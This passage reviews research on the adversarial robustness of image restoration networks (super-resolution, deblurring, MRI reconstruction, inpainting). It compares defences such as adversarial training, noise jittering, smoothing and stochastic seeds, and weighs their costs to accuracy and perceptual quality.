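The earlier example of points between two concentric ellipses involves the same choice between precision and recall, but consistency causes it there. A consistent output must keep the horizontal coordinate it receives, so it moves steadily from left to right as y increases and has to pass either above or below the hole.

The obstacle disappears if we drop the consistency requirement. The region between the ellipses is a ring, so a continuous curve can go around it without entering the hole. If the measurement contained two numbers, a network could map one to a position around the ring and the other to a distance from the centre, covering the whole region with a moderate Lipschitz constant. This would not work if the region were two separate clusters, because a continuous curve from one to the other would have to leave the region.

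So it matters whether natural images form a connected region with holes or a set of separate clusters. Salmona and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They suggest that the success of GANs on celebrity photographs may be a sign that faces don't form well-separated clusters. In their tests, generators did better on the full range of handwritten 3s and 7s than on noisy copies of one 3 and one 7, probably because real handwriting fills some of the space between the digits. This evidence is indirect, because a GAN can also succeed on separate clusters if its output changes sharply with small changes in its input.

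The answer may well depend on what the image shows. Gradual changes of age, hair and expression can turn one face into another, with every face in between looking real. Printed text has fewer realistic intermediates. On a number plate, for example, a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8 is not a digit. A deterministic network that always returns legible plates must therefore switch abruptly from one digit to another at some point as its input changes gradually, whether or not it is consistent.

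Even for a known distribution, the most accurate natural-looking method may not be the most stable one. Optimal transport has been proved to have the smallest Lipschitz constant only in one dimension, and Salmona and colleagues know of no extension to higher dimensions. A developer could also accept less than perfect realism. Freirich and colleagues prove that weighted averages of the outputs of the MMSE estimator and the most accurate natural-looking method give the lowest error at every level of perceptual quality in between. For any change to the input, the averaged output moves by at most the weighted average of the two methods' movements, so giving up some realism also removes some of the steepness. Freirich and colleagues tried such averages with two existing super-resolution networks, EDSR and ESRGAN. One average had about the same error as SRGAN and a better perceptual score, but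 they did not test it against adversarial attacks.

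## Can robustness training protect networks trained for accuracy?

A network trained on squared error produces blurry images, so the trade-off between joint perceptual quality and stability does not prevent it from being stable. Yet in tests by Choi and colleagues, the outputs of EDSR and RCAN changed by about 40 grey levels per pixel under an attack limited to 8, so something other than this trade-off makes these networks fragile. If accuracy doesn't require the fragility, robustness training might remove it with little loss of accuracy.

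### How stable is a perfect average?

In 2023, Ohayon and colleagues noted that if a small change to the input barely changes the posterior, the MMSE estimator should be stable too, because it returns the posterior's average. The distance between the averages before and after the change is at most the Wasserstein distance between the two posteriors, which is the average distance between their images when they are matched as closely as possible.

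A method that returns the single most probable image isn't necessarily as stable as one that returns the average, though they expect it to be. If image A has a probability of 51% and image B 49%, moving two percentage points from A to B makes B the more probable image, and the output jumps from A to B. The average moves by only 2% of the distance between them.

The condition on the posterior can also fail. For a single number measured with Gaussian noise, the slope of the MMSE estimator is

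(variance of the posterior) / (variance of the noise)

so the ideal method is steep when the noise is weak but the measurement still leaves a lot of doubt. Blur can create this situation. Take the fine texture from the earlier blur example, which has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, of which 1% survives the blur. With sensor noise of 1 grey level, the MMSE estimator multiplies the measured texture by 0.99. With noise of 0.1, half of the measured variance is real texture, and the best estimate multiplies it by 50.

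Accuracy therefore requires some sensitivity. Nobody can compute the ideal gain for photographs, so it is hard to say how much of EDSR's gain of about 16 is excess. But Choi and colleagues saw fingerprint-like patterns in most attacked outputs. No plausible original contains such patterns, so the average of the plausible originals wouldn't either.

### Inputs that training never covers

The simplest explanation is that training controls a network's behavior only on inputs like those in the training set. An attacked picture contains a faint pattern that no camera or downscaling program would produce. If the degradation has no noise, the posterior for such an input may not exist. Squared error on clean examples doesn't constrain the network's output there either, so two networks with the same test error can respond to the attacked picture very differently.

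In *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2021) found signs of this inside a super-resolution network. They used the discrete cosine transform to split the network's internal features into patterns from coarse to fine. Attacked inputs produced much stronger fine patterns than clean inputs did.

Architecture affects what happens on these unfamiliar inputs. Agnihotri and colleagues trained two versions of a deblurring network that lies halfway between their baseline and NAFNet. One used GELU, a smooth activation function, and the other used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Neither had any robustness training. Under a five-step attack limited to 8/255, the GELU version scored 6.02 dB and the ReLU version 13.87 dB. Both scores are poor, but a difference of almost 8 dB from changing one component is hard to attribute to the goal of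 accuracy.

### Restoring more than the measurement contains

The older trade-off between accuracy and stability gives a different reason, since a method that accurately restores two distinct images from nearly equal measurements must be steep. If the images are a distance D apart, their measurements η apart and the errors at most e, then

Lip(f) ≥ (D − 2e)/η

and the bound has no ceiling as η shrinks. A method that restores such pairs well lacks what Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *The Troublesome Kernel*, call kernel awareness, where the kernel is the set of patterns that the measurement process turns into zero. They argue that ordinary training tends to produce such methods, whatever the architecture, because a training set can contain images that differ mostly by a pattern in or near the kernel.

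They also prove that the damaging input changes fill whole regions, so a damaging change remains damaging when altered slightly, and random noise can fall in such a region by chance. To illustrate this, they tested a network that reconstructs MRI scans by adding 100 random noise patterns to a scan, one at a time. They picked by eye the result with the largest artefact, a false dark area. This makes it unlikely that only adversarial changes cause artefacts in that network, but picking the worst of 100 results doesn't show how often a user would see such an artefact.

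For some problems, the paper shows that a network can beat older methods only by becoming unstable, and that the instability grows with the improvement. For a large class of problems that includes MRI, adding two images to the training set can turn a stable optimum into an unstable one. *SIAM Review* published a later version in 2025, and *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cites it alongside newer work on computable accuracy bounds.

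This probably doesn't explain the fragile super-resolution networks on its own. SRResNet's score of 27.58 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 10.7 grey levels. At that error, the bound is positive only for two originals more than 21 levels apart that have almost the same small picture. If the network were a perfect MMSE estimator, two random images from the posterior would typically be only √2 times its error apart, or about 15 levels. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't force the network to be unstable. The result could still apply to a network that has partly memorised its training images.

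### The dispute over medical scans

The same question caused a dispute in medical imaging, where networks reconstruct MRI and CT scans from incomplete measurements. Antun and colleagues reported severe instabilities in 2020, and Gottschling and colleagues reproduce several of their examples. Small changes to the scanned image produced large artefacts in the output of AUTOMAP, an MRI network. Another MRI network, Deep MRI, added a detail that a viewer could not easily dismiss as physically impossible. Sparse regularisation, an older method that looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple description, was about as accurate and much more stable.

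Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They found that standard networks withstood both random noise and adversarial changes to the measurements, without any sophisticated defence. They searched for the changes that increased the reconstruction error the most, and compared the networks with total-variation minimisation, a provably robust kind of sparse regularisation that favours images with little difference between neighbouring pixels.

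Noise during training may account for part of the disagreement. Gandikota et al. and a later study of noise training both cite Genzel et al. for evidence that training with noise improves robustness. A developer who adds noise only to imitate a real scanner may therefore also make the network more robust.

How vulnerable networks appear also depends on the method they are compared with. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) reviews studies that found sparse methods about as sensitive to attack as networks. This contradicts the comparison with AUTOMAP and suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from the missing measurements, whatever the method. According to the paper, the increase in squared error in most imaging problems is roughly proportional to the energy of the input change. A network with a finite gain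 would behave this way, although the gain may be large.

On this evidence, some reconstruction networks are badly unstable, but Gottschling and colleagues' claim that deep learning is "typically unstable" for these problems is too broad. AUTOMAP is a poor representative of networks trained on noisy data.

*The Troublesome Kernel* includes an example of a different kind of failure, in which the network responds too little to a real change in the image. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses received a picture that also contained a bird and a logo. It washed them out and distorted an ellipse next to them. Robustness training wouldn't fix this and could make it worse, since it rewards a network for ignoring small changes. A radiologist needs the network to ignore a faint attack pattern but preserve a faint tumour. Gandikota and colleagues mention a 2020 study that addressed the second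 need by searching for tiny features that an MRI network failed to recover, then training the network on them to make it more sensitive.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training, which comes from work on image classifiers, looks for network weights θ that minimise the error under the worst allowed change:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² ]

The training program alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, it attacks each input for a few steps to find a harmful δ. It then fixes δ and adjusts the weights to move the output for y + δ closer to the true image x. Unlike most attackers, the program has the true image, so it can maximise the error rather than just the change in the output.

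Each step in the search for an attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so running a ten-step attack on every image multiplies the computation for training by about eleven. Some researchers have trained a second network to produce the attacks instead. Agnihotri and colleagues used a single step of the full size ε and attacked only half the images in each batch, which increases computation by roughly half.

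They set ε to 8/255 and trained three networks on GoPro, a set of motion-blurred photographs with known sharp versions. The table gives each network's accuracy in dB, with and without robustness training, on clean inputs and under CosPGD, an attack designed for networks that predict every pixel.

| Network | Clean | 5-step attack | 20-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.36 | 7.59 |
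| Restormer, adversarially trained | 30.25 | 24.49 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 7.85 |
| Baseline, adversarially trained | 30.37 | 15.47 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 8.67 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 29.91 | 17.33 | 12.30 |

Restormer benefited most. Its typical error under the 20-step attack fell from about 106 grey levels to 21, while NAFNet and the baseline still failed, with typical errors of about 62. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer does better because it is larger and uses self-attention, which lets distant parts of the network's features influence each other. But their halfway network has neither advantage and reached 20.15 dB after the same training, so neither seems necessary.

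The clean scores fell by 1.74 to 2.96 dB, which corresponds to a 49% increase in squared error for Restormer and a 98% increase for NAFNet. Agnihotri and colleagues call this loss slight, but developers of deblurring networks compete over much smaller differences.

The training attack was also weaker than the test attack. A fair test should use the stronger attack, but even 20 steps may be too few. Protected Restormer lost another 1.9 dB between 10 and 20 steps, more than between 5 and 10, so its score had not levelled off. A network can learn to resist a single large step without becoming stable throughout the region around the input, so an attacker who takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, may still find a harmful change.

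Another of their experiments shows how misleading a one-step test can be. With the limit reduced to 2/255 and no robustness training, the halfway network with GELU scored 25.14 dB after one attack step, ahead of NAFNet (22.54 dB) and the baseline (21.38 dB). After five steps it scored 8.56 dB, far below NAFNet (18.46 dB) and the baseline (16.99 dB).

### Filtering out the attack

Yue and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter that acts on the features at several points in the network. Attacks mostly add fine patterns, so the filter applies the discrete cosine transform, keeps the coarse patterns and randomly erases some of the finer ones. The cutoff varies at random between 43% and 50% of the highest frequency. They worked with RealSR, a set of photographs taken at different focal lengths, so the small and large pictures both come from a camera.

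A filter like this also removes real detail, so Yue and colleagues added a small classifier that turns the filters off if the input looks clean. They tested each part on CDC, a super-resolution network designed for real photographs. The attack took two steps in training, with a limit of 6/255, and ten steps in testing. The scores are again in dB against the true image.

| Version of CDC | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
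| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random filter | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Random filter and adversarial training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| Random filter, adversarial training and classifier | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

Adversarial training alone barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures but helped little against attacks at 4/255. The filter helped more, and combining the two helped most. With the classifier, the network also regained nearly all of its clean accuracy.

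That last result depends on the attacker not targeting the classifier. Yue and colleagues left the classifier out of the attacks they used in adversarial training, and they tested with the standard attack, which is designed only to damage the output. An attacker who knows the whole system could look for a change that damages the output but that the classifier labels as clean, which would turn the filters off. The random erasing can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because each gradient applies to only one random choice, and averaging over many choices would give a better direction. The 26.88 dB is therefore an upper estimate of the protection against a well-informed attacker.

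A fixed filter, without adversarial training or a classifier, reached 21.80 dB at 8/255, compared with 23.97 dB for the random filter. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness helps, but part of the gap could arise because a random system is harder to attack with an ordinary gradient.

### Training with random noise

Jittering is much cheaper than adversarial training. The developer adds fresh random noise w to each input and trains the network to return the same clean image, which minimises

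E[ ‖f(y + w) − x‖² ]

For a linear method, the expected error under jittering equals the ordinary error plus the noise variance times the sum of the squared gains in all directions. Jittering therefore pushes all the gains down without having to find the worst one.

Krainovic and colleagues prove that for one kind of denoising this is as good as training against the worst case. They assume that the clean signal lies in a known subspace, a flat region with d dimensions inside the space of all n-pixel images. The best linear denoiser projects the input onto this subspace and then multiplies it by a factor α below 1. Protection against attacks of length ε requires a smaller α, and jittering with the right amount of noise leads to exactly that α. (The proof covers symmetric linear methods in the limit of large d.)

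If the signal has energy S and the noise within the subspace has energy N, the error of the protected denoiser when nobody attacks is

S · N / (S + N − ε²)

which rises with ε, so protection always has a price. The table uses their formulas with S = 1 and N = 0.04. An attack of length 0.5 is half as long as the signal itself.

| Attack length ε | Factor α | Protected, no attack | Protected, attacked | Unprotected, attacked |
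| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.0385 | 0.0385 | 0.0385 |
| 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.0388 | 0.0849 | 0.0854 |
| 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.0421 | 0.226 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.0506 | 0.425 | 0.458 |

Protecting the denoiser hardly helps. At ε = 0.5, it reduces the error under attack by 7% but raises the ordinary error by 32%. The unprotected denoiser is the MMSE estimator for this problem and is already stable because its gain is below 1. In the deblurring experiment, by contrast, adversarial training reduced Restormer's squared error under the five-step attack by a factor of about 20. The problems differ, but such a large improvement suggests that training mainly removed sensitivity that the network didn't need for accuracy.

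The theory also explains why random noise is such a weak attack. To match an attack of length 0.3, the jittering noise needs a length of about 0.26 within the subspace, but most of the noise falls outside it. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the noise needs a total length of about 2.6, nearly nine times that of the attack.

Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-nets, a common type of convolutional network, on natural images and MRI scans. For denoising, jittering gave about the same worst-case error as adversarial training. For deblurring and for MRI from few measurements, it helped, but less than adversarial training. This is probably because the gains in these problems differ between directions, and jittering reduces all of them, including some that the network needs for accuracy and that an attacker wouldn't choose.

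The amount of noise used in training has to suit the attack. Gandikota and colleagues tested a deep Wiener network that had been trained with noise, and it still failed at 4/255. Krainovic and colleagues point out that its developers had trained it at constant noise levels. Nobody had chosen those levels to match an attack, so the failure shows that some noise in the training data doesn't guarantee robustness, but it provides little evidence about jittering at a suitable level.

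### Averaging and hard limits

Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but after training. The smoothed network runs the original one on many noisy copies of the input and returns the average output,

g(y) = E[ f(y + w) ]

For classifiers, this gives a proof that the label cannot change within a certain distance of the input, whatever the original network. A similar bound holds for a restoration network. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel and the outputs stay between 0 and 255, no output pixel of g can change faster than about 102/σ per unit of input distance.

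For σ = 10, that is about 10 grey levels per unit of attack length. An attack that changes every pixel of a 32×32 grey picture by one level has a length of 32. The bound would therefore allow a change of more than 300 levels, more than the whole range, and it gets worse as the picture gets larger. Smoothing may still work well in practice, though it needs many runs per picture and a network that can handle the added noise.

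Averaging outputs over nearby inputs suits a network trained for accuracy, because its ideal output is already an average. If a network was trained to produce natural-looking outputs, however, averaging can make them look less natural. In the unit square, for example, averaging a fine zigzag over nearby inputs gives a height of about ½ everywhere, which is the MMSE estimator.

A developer can also limit the Lipschitz constant directly. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if each layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too. However, many restoration networks add the output of each block to its input. Even if a block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the guaranteed limit for 16 such blocks in a row is 2^16, or 65,536. To get a useful guarantee, the developer has to reduce the blocks' constants or change the design.

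A strict limit can also prevent the network from producing the right answer. In the blur example with weak noise, the MMSE estimator multiplies the measured texture by 50, so a network with a limit of 1 would leave most of the blur in place. The limit should be close to the gain that accuracy requires, but that gain is unknown for photographs.

### More stable or just smoother?

A deblurring network that returned its input unchanged would have a gain of 1 and pass any test of stability. A good score under attack therefore means little unless the network still restores clean images well. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that their protected networks produce significantly blurry images. Their halfway network barely deblurred clean images even before adversarial training, so its 20.15 dB under attack may partly reflect how little it changes its input.

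The MMSE estimator is smooth, so smoothness in these networks is not necessarily a fault. The clean error is a better guide to whether robustness training has harmed them. If the training only removed excess sensitivity, the clean error would stay about the same. In the deblurring experiment it rose by half or more, so the training must also have suppressed detail that the networks had been restoring correctly. In the super-resolution experiment, adversarial training alone raised the clean squared error by only about 1%, which suggests that networks can gain some protection with almost no loss of accuracy. The two experiments differ in task, network and training attack, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

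All these defences date from 2023 or earlier. Newer networks such as CiaoSR and SSMTF were still vulnerable in the attack studies of 2025 and 2026, so better architectures alone have not solved the problem.

The benefit also depends on the size of the attack. In both experiments it was largest at 8/255, where a careful viewer might notice the change to the input. At 1/255, which nobody would see, the complete defence of Yue and colleagues scored 28.61 dB, against 28.37 dB for unprotected CDC. CARN, a small network with no defence, scored higher than both, at 28.72 dB.

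## What happens when natural-looking networks are trained to be robust?

A deterministic network with natural-looking outputs must be sensitive to its input to cover the variety of natural images. The theory therefore predicts that robustness training will make its outputs less natural, and that a network with a random seed can avoid this loss. Ohayon and colleagues tested both predictions in 2023. They first had to define stability for a network whose output changes even when its input stays the same.

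### Stability of a random output

In the two-image world, a posterior sampler may return A on one run and B on the next for the same input. This difference comes from the sampler's randomness and is not evidence of sensitivity to the input. A small input change should leave the mix of outputs the same, half A and half B.

Ohayon and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of a network at an input y as

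max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of W₂²( p(X̂ | y), p(X̂ | y + δ) )

This is the largest squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the network's outputs for y and its outputs for an altered input y + δ. Averaging it over all inputs gives a measure for the whole network. A deterministic network has only one output for each input, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is just ‖f(y) − f(y + δ)‖.

This quantity is too hard to compute during training, because every step of the search for δ would require the best matching between two large sets of images. The trainable substitute compares outputs that share a seed:

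max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ ‖G(y, Z) − G(y + δ, Z)‖² ]

where the average is over seeds Z. The substitute is never smaller than the original. W₂² is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of matching the outputs for y with those for y + δ, and pairing outputs with the same seed is one of those ways. Since this is true for every δ, it is also true for the worst one. A network with a small same-seed difference therefore has a stable mix of outputs.

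The reverse doesn't hold. In the striped-image example, with overall brightness varying from 140 to 160, a network could return A on heads for inputs between 140.0 and 140.1, but A on tails for inputs between 140.1 and 140.2. The mix is half A and half B everywhere, yet with the coin held fixed, a change of 0.1 grey levels turns A into B. This is fragility under the substitute measure. Training can remove it by assigning heads to A at every brightness, without affecting realism. If the output is a single number, the two measures always agree once larger seeds give larger outputs. With more dimensions, there may be no single arrangement of seeds that suits every pair of inputs, and the penalty may then be stricter than a stable mix requires.

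The substitute also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the seed, because it uses a single δ for all seeds. An attacker who knows the seed can tailor δ to it and will usually do more damage. Developers who fix the seed to make their pictures repeatable make such an attack easier.

### A seed for the disk problem

Ohayon and colleagues first tried the penalty on the problem of recovering a point in the disk from its horizontal position. They trained two GANs with a seed and two without, using the penalty on one of each pair. Without a seed, the penalty flattened the zigzag, which then missed more of the disk, so recall fell. Both networks with a seed had precision and recall above 0.95.

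The stability figures for these networks are harder to interpret. The table gives the root-mean-square output change in thousandths for input changes of at most one thousandth.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No seed | 3.62 | 0.77 |
| Seed | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Ohayon and colleagues label these numbers "higher is better", but by their own formula a higher number means a less stable network. The label also makes no sense because it would make the erratic zigzag the most stable of the four. If lower is better, the penalty made the deterministic network nearly five times as stable, as intended, but made the stochastic network about a quarter as stable.

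In the disk problem, the possible heights narrow towards the edge of the disk, so even a perfect posterior sampler's output must change with its input. The exact solution gives a root-mean-square change in height of ε/√3, or 0.58 in the table's units. The penalised stochastic network's 0.51 is close to that, but 0.13 is too low for a perfect sampler if the attack uses its full allowance. The search may have stopped short of the 0.001 limit, since it took only four steps of about 0.0001 each, or the table may contain an error. Either way, these numbers are not evidence that the penalty makes a stochastic network more stable.

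### Four networks for masked faces

The main experiment uses celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, reduced to 64×64 pixels. A mask hides the upper three quarters of each picture, and the network fills them in. It then copies the visible quarter from the input into the output, so every output is exactly consistent with the input.

All four networks are the same U-Net. Two of them receive random numbers at four levels of the network, and the other two receive zeros instead. The training loss is

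L_GAN + λ · L_R

where L_R is the same-seed penalty and λ is either 0 or 500. There is no pixel loss. The discriminator doesn't see the input, and with exact consistency it doesn't need to.

For each input, five optimisation steps search for the worst change, using ten seeds if the network is stochastic. A stochastic network therefore needs about 50 extra passes per input, and Ohayon and colleagues applied the penalty only at every third training step. They kept the PSNR between the original and attacked inputs above 32.9 dB. This limit corresponds to a change of about 6 grey levels per pixel over the whole frame, or about 11 if the attack changes only the visible quarter.

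| Network | FID | Precision | Recall | Output PSNR under attack | Variation per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | 14.37 | 0.670 | 0.382 | 3.5 dB | 0 |
| Deterministic, with penalty | 39.09 | 0.533 | 0.022 | 23.7 dB | 0 |
| Stochastic | 14.10 | 0.670 | 0.388 | 6.9 dB | 0.007 |
| Stochastic, with penalty | 19.27 | 0.634 | 0.268 | 26.2 dB | 0.105 |

The PSNR compares the outputs for the clean and attacked inputs. The last column is the standard deviation of each pixel over 32 outputs for the same input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

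Without the penalty, the deterministic and stochastic networks have almost the same quality, and both fail badly under attack. The penalty reduces the deterministic network's typical output change from about 170 to 17 grey levels, and the stochastic network's from about 115 to 12. But the deterministic network's FID nearly triples and its recall almost disappears. Its precision falls by only a fifth, so many of its faces still look real. It mainly loses variety, just as a flatter curve covers less of the disk.

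The stochastic network with the penalty has half the FID of its deterministic counterpart and is also slightly more stable, so it didn't keep its quality by becoming more sensitive. Because the two networks have the same design, training photographs and loss, the seed is the most likely reason for the difference. This is better evidence than Ohayon and colleagues' 2024 comparison of published super-resolution networks, where every natural-looking network was both deterministic and a GAN.

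### What the stochastic network lost

For stochastic models, the penalty raised the FID by 37% and lowered recall by 31%. These losses are small only in comparison with those of the deterministic network, so Ohayon and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that the penalty "hardly influences" the perceptual quality of stochastic models.

In theory, a stochastic network can be both natural-looking and stable if the posterior is stable, but training still has to find such a network. Some of the loss in quality may therefore come from imperfect training. It may also come from the weight of 500, since a smaller weight might have given most of the stability while reducing quality less. With only two values of λ, we can't tell how quality and stability trade off between them. Ohayon and colleagues also report only one figure per network and no variation between training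 runs, though the gap between FIDs of 19 and 39 is probably too wide to be chance.

The stability figures of 23.7 and 26.2 dB are upper estimates because they come from a weak test. The evaluation attack used the same five steps and settings as the training attack. Its steps were also coarse, since each could move a pixel by about its full range before the program shrank the whole change back to the allowed length. Each step therefore largely overwrote the last. A finer search could well find worse changes, as it did for the adversarially trained deblurring networks.

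This affects the comparison between the two penalised networks less, because both were tested with the same kind of search. The search may still have favoured the stochastic network slightly, since ten random seeds give only a noisy estimate of the best direction.

Without the penalty, the attack also had an effect that the theory doesn't predict. It changed the deterministic network's outputs by about 170 grey levels per pixel, while two images of random noise, with every grey level equally likely, differ by about 104. The attack therefore can't usually have turned one plausible face into another. The network's last layer doesn't limit its output values, so they may have left the normal range. The attack probably produced inputs unlike any in the training set, for which the GAN loss doesn't constrain the outputs.

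The penalty therefore removed both the useless sensitivity already seen in accuracy-trained networks and the sensitivity that a deterministic network needs to produce varied faces. The rise in FID suggests how much of this second kind the network lost.

### Why the seed went unused

Before robustness training, the stochastic network was fragile because it barely used its seed. Its 32 outputs for one input differed by only about 2 grey levels, so in practice it was deterministic. This failure, called conditional mode collapse, was already well known. *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the usual outcome for conditional GANs.

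*Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) attributes the collapse to the input, which determines much of the output's structure and usually contains more values than the seed. The number of values can't be the whole explanation, because in later 16× super-resolution experiments by Ohayon and colleagues, the input had only 48 values and the seed had thousands, but the network without the penalty still produced almost no variation.

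A more general reason is that the loss doesn't reward varying the output for a given input. The discriminator evaluates one output at a time, so it never compares two outputs for the same input. In the unit square, it can barely distinguish a fine zigzag from a random height. A network with a seed could learn either, but Ohayon and colleagues infer from their results that the zigzag is easier to learn.

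The zigzag incurs a large penalty because, with 100 cycles in the unit square, an input change of 0.001 moves the height by up to 0.2. A network that returns its seed as the height also fills the square, but its height doesn't change with the input. A network that always returns the average height would be just as stable, but the discriminator would reject it. Only the network that uses a seed, which a deterministic network doesn't have, does well on both parts of the loss.

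The results on faces fit this. The variation per input rose fifteenfold, from 0.007 to 0.105 (about 2 to 27 grey levels). The visible quarter never varies, so the average over the part the network filled in is about 36 grey levels. Given the same strip from the bottom of a portrait, the penalised network produced people of different genders with different hair.

Only the combination of seed and penalty worked as a defence. With the seed alone, GAN training produced a fragile network even though a stable one was possible.

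### Other ways to restore variety

Earlier remedies for mode collapse reward variety directly. Yang and colleagues add a loss term that encourages different outputs for different seeds, and developers can adjust its weight to balance variety against visual quality. The term made outputs much more diverse in their tests, which included filling in missing image regions. This kind of reward doesn't require the network to be stable when its input changes, so some of the zigzag may remain.

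Some penalties that look sensible make the collapse worse. One proposal was to generate several outputs for each input and train their average to match the true image in squared error. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) explains why this fails. For P outputs per input, the expected error is

(squared error of the network's mean output) + (variance of its outputs) / P

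The network can eliminate the second term by returning the same picture every time. The paper shows this collapse in a small example and in MRI reconstruction. It proposes a different error measure and a reward for the standard deviation of the outputs, chosen so that the best network's outputs vary as much as samples from the posterior.

The robustness penalty has no such target. It penalises the network for drawing its variety from small details of the input, while the discriminator determines how much variety there is. The ideal result for an exactly consistent network is still the posterior, but Ohayon and colleagues don't check how close the penalised network comes to it. Its recall suggests that it falls short, since it now returns many faces for each input but covers fewer natural faces overall than before.

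A simple check can show that a network is not a posterior sampler, without requiring the posterior itself. For a posterior sampler, the true image follows the same distribution as the outputs for a given input, so the average squared distance between the true image and an output must equal that between two outputs. If the outputs are closer to one another than to the true image, they vary too little or are systematically off.

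### Super-resolution at 4×, 8× and 16×

Ohayon and colleagues repeated the comparison for super-resolution of images shrunk by block averaging, using CelebA faces and varied 64×64 photographs from ImageNet. The inputs were 16×16 pixels at 4×, 8×8 at 8× and 4×4 at 16×. A final layer made each output exactly consistent with its input, and the attack limit was about 5 grey levels per pixel at every scale.

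The deterministic network with the penalty had the worst FID at every scale, and the gap between it and the other three networks grew with the scaling factor. Precision stayed about the same for all networks and scales, but the penalized network's recall dropped. As in the inpainting experiment, its images looked natural but covered too few of the possibilities.

The growing gap is expected from the theory. A 4×4 picture of a face is consistent with many more originals than a 16×16 one, so a stable network with one output per input has to leave out more of them. Only the stochastic network with the penalty produced more variation per input as the scaling factor grew. Its seed therefore had more effect when the input contained less information, as it would in a posterior sampler.

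These pictures are still small, and a 64×64 face has little fine texture such as skin or individual hairs, where published super-resolution networks add much of their detail. The ImageNet results show that the effect isn't specific to faces, but not whether the penalty works as well for a large network that produces pictures with millions of pixels.

### SRFlow against ESRGAN

SRFlow is a stochastic super-resolution network whose outputs are about as sharp as ESRGAN's. Comparing the two can help show whether GAN-trained networks are so fragile because they amplify texture or because they lack randomness.

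*SRFlow* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2020) uses a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns random noise into an image, guided by the low-resolution input. Training uses no discriminator. It runs the chain backwards to convert the true image into noise, and adjusts the weights to make the true image as probable as possible. This loss strongly discourages mode collapse, because a network that returned one image per input would give almost no probability to a true image that differed from it.

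Ohayon and colleagues tested the published SRFlow model against the gradient attack of Choi and colleagues, averaging the results over ten seeds. SRFlow was much more stable than ESRGAN at every attack limit on all three standard sets of test photographs. It was about as stable as EDSR and most of the other accuracy-trained networks.

This result counts against the idea that sharp outputs are enough to make a network fragile. But the networks trained for accuracy are also fragile, so SRFlow still seems fragile, only less so than ESRGAN.

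SRFlow is a flow that learns probabilities and ESRGAN is a GAN, so GAN training, rather than the seed, could still explain the difference in robustness. Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as their reason for using GANs in the four-way experiment, where they could switch the seed off and leave everything else the same. The attack on SRFlow also had to work for ten seeds at once, and an attacker who knew the seed would probably have changed the output more.

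### Flows that explode

Normalizing flows have an instability of their own, which an average over test pictures can hide. Hong, Park and Chun (2022), in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, traced it to the steps that depend on the input picture. In training, such a step multiplies a value x by a scale s and adds a shift t:

x → s · x + t

To generate an image, the network reverses this step by dividing by s. For most inputs s is close to 1, but for an unfamiliar input it can be close to zero, and the division then produces enormous values. In a two-dimensional example, one such step increased the variance more than 10,000-fold. Researchers call this failure an exploding inverse, and in pictures it appears as patches of black or random bright colours.

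Hong and colleagues drew ten outputs for each test picture from FS-NCSR, a descendant of SRFlow. At least one output contained an infinite pixel value for 2% of ordinary pictures and 30% of pictures from an unusual set. The ordinary pictures came from the same kind of source as the training set, but the part of the network that reads the input tended to produce unusual features for those that failed. Raising the minimum value of s to 0.1 removed the infinite values but not the visible errors. Replacing the scaling step with a curve that has a slope of 1 for large values removed both in their tests.

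SRFlow itself has the same problem with exploding inverses. *Boosting Flow-based Generative Super-Resolution Models via Learned Prior* (2024) reports that their frequency depends on the temperature, a factor that multiplies the random noise. They occurred with a probability of 6.7% at a temperature of 1.0, 0.8% at 0.9 and 0% at 0.8. The outputs were closest to the originals in a perceptual comparison at 0.9. Lowering the temperature makes SRFlow more reliable, but its outputs become less varied and, at 0.8, look somewhat less natural.

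None of these failures involved an attacker, but an attacker also works with unfamiliar inputs and could search directly for a change that pushes s towards zero. The attack on SRFlow was designed to increase the average output change over ten seeds, so it is unclear how often it would have found such an input. A seed lets a network produce natural-looking images without a zigzag, but it doesn't prevent instability caused by the network's design.

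### A test on larger faces

No one seems to have independently repeated the four-way experiment. The closest work is by Hotegni and colleagues, who trained stochastic restorers for stability on 512×512 face images, which have 64 times as many pixels as those used by Ohayon and colleagues. Both of their models follow a learned flow towards a clean image. One starts from the degraded image with some noise added, and the other starts from pure noise and takes the degraded image as input at every step.

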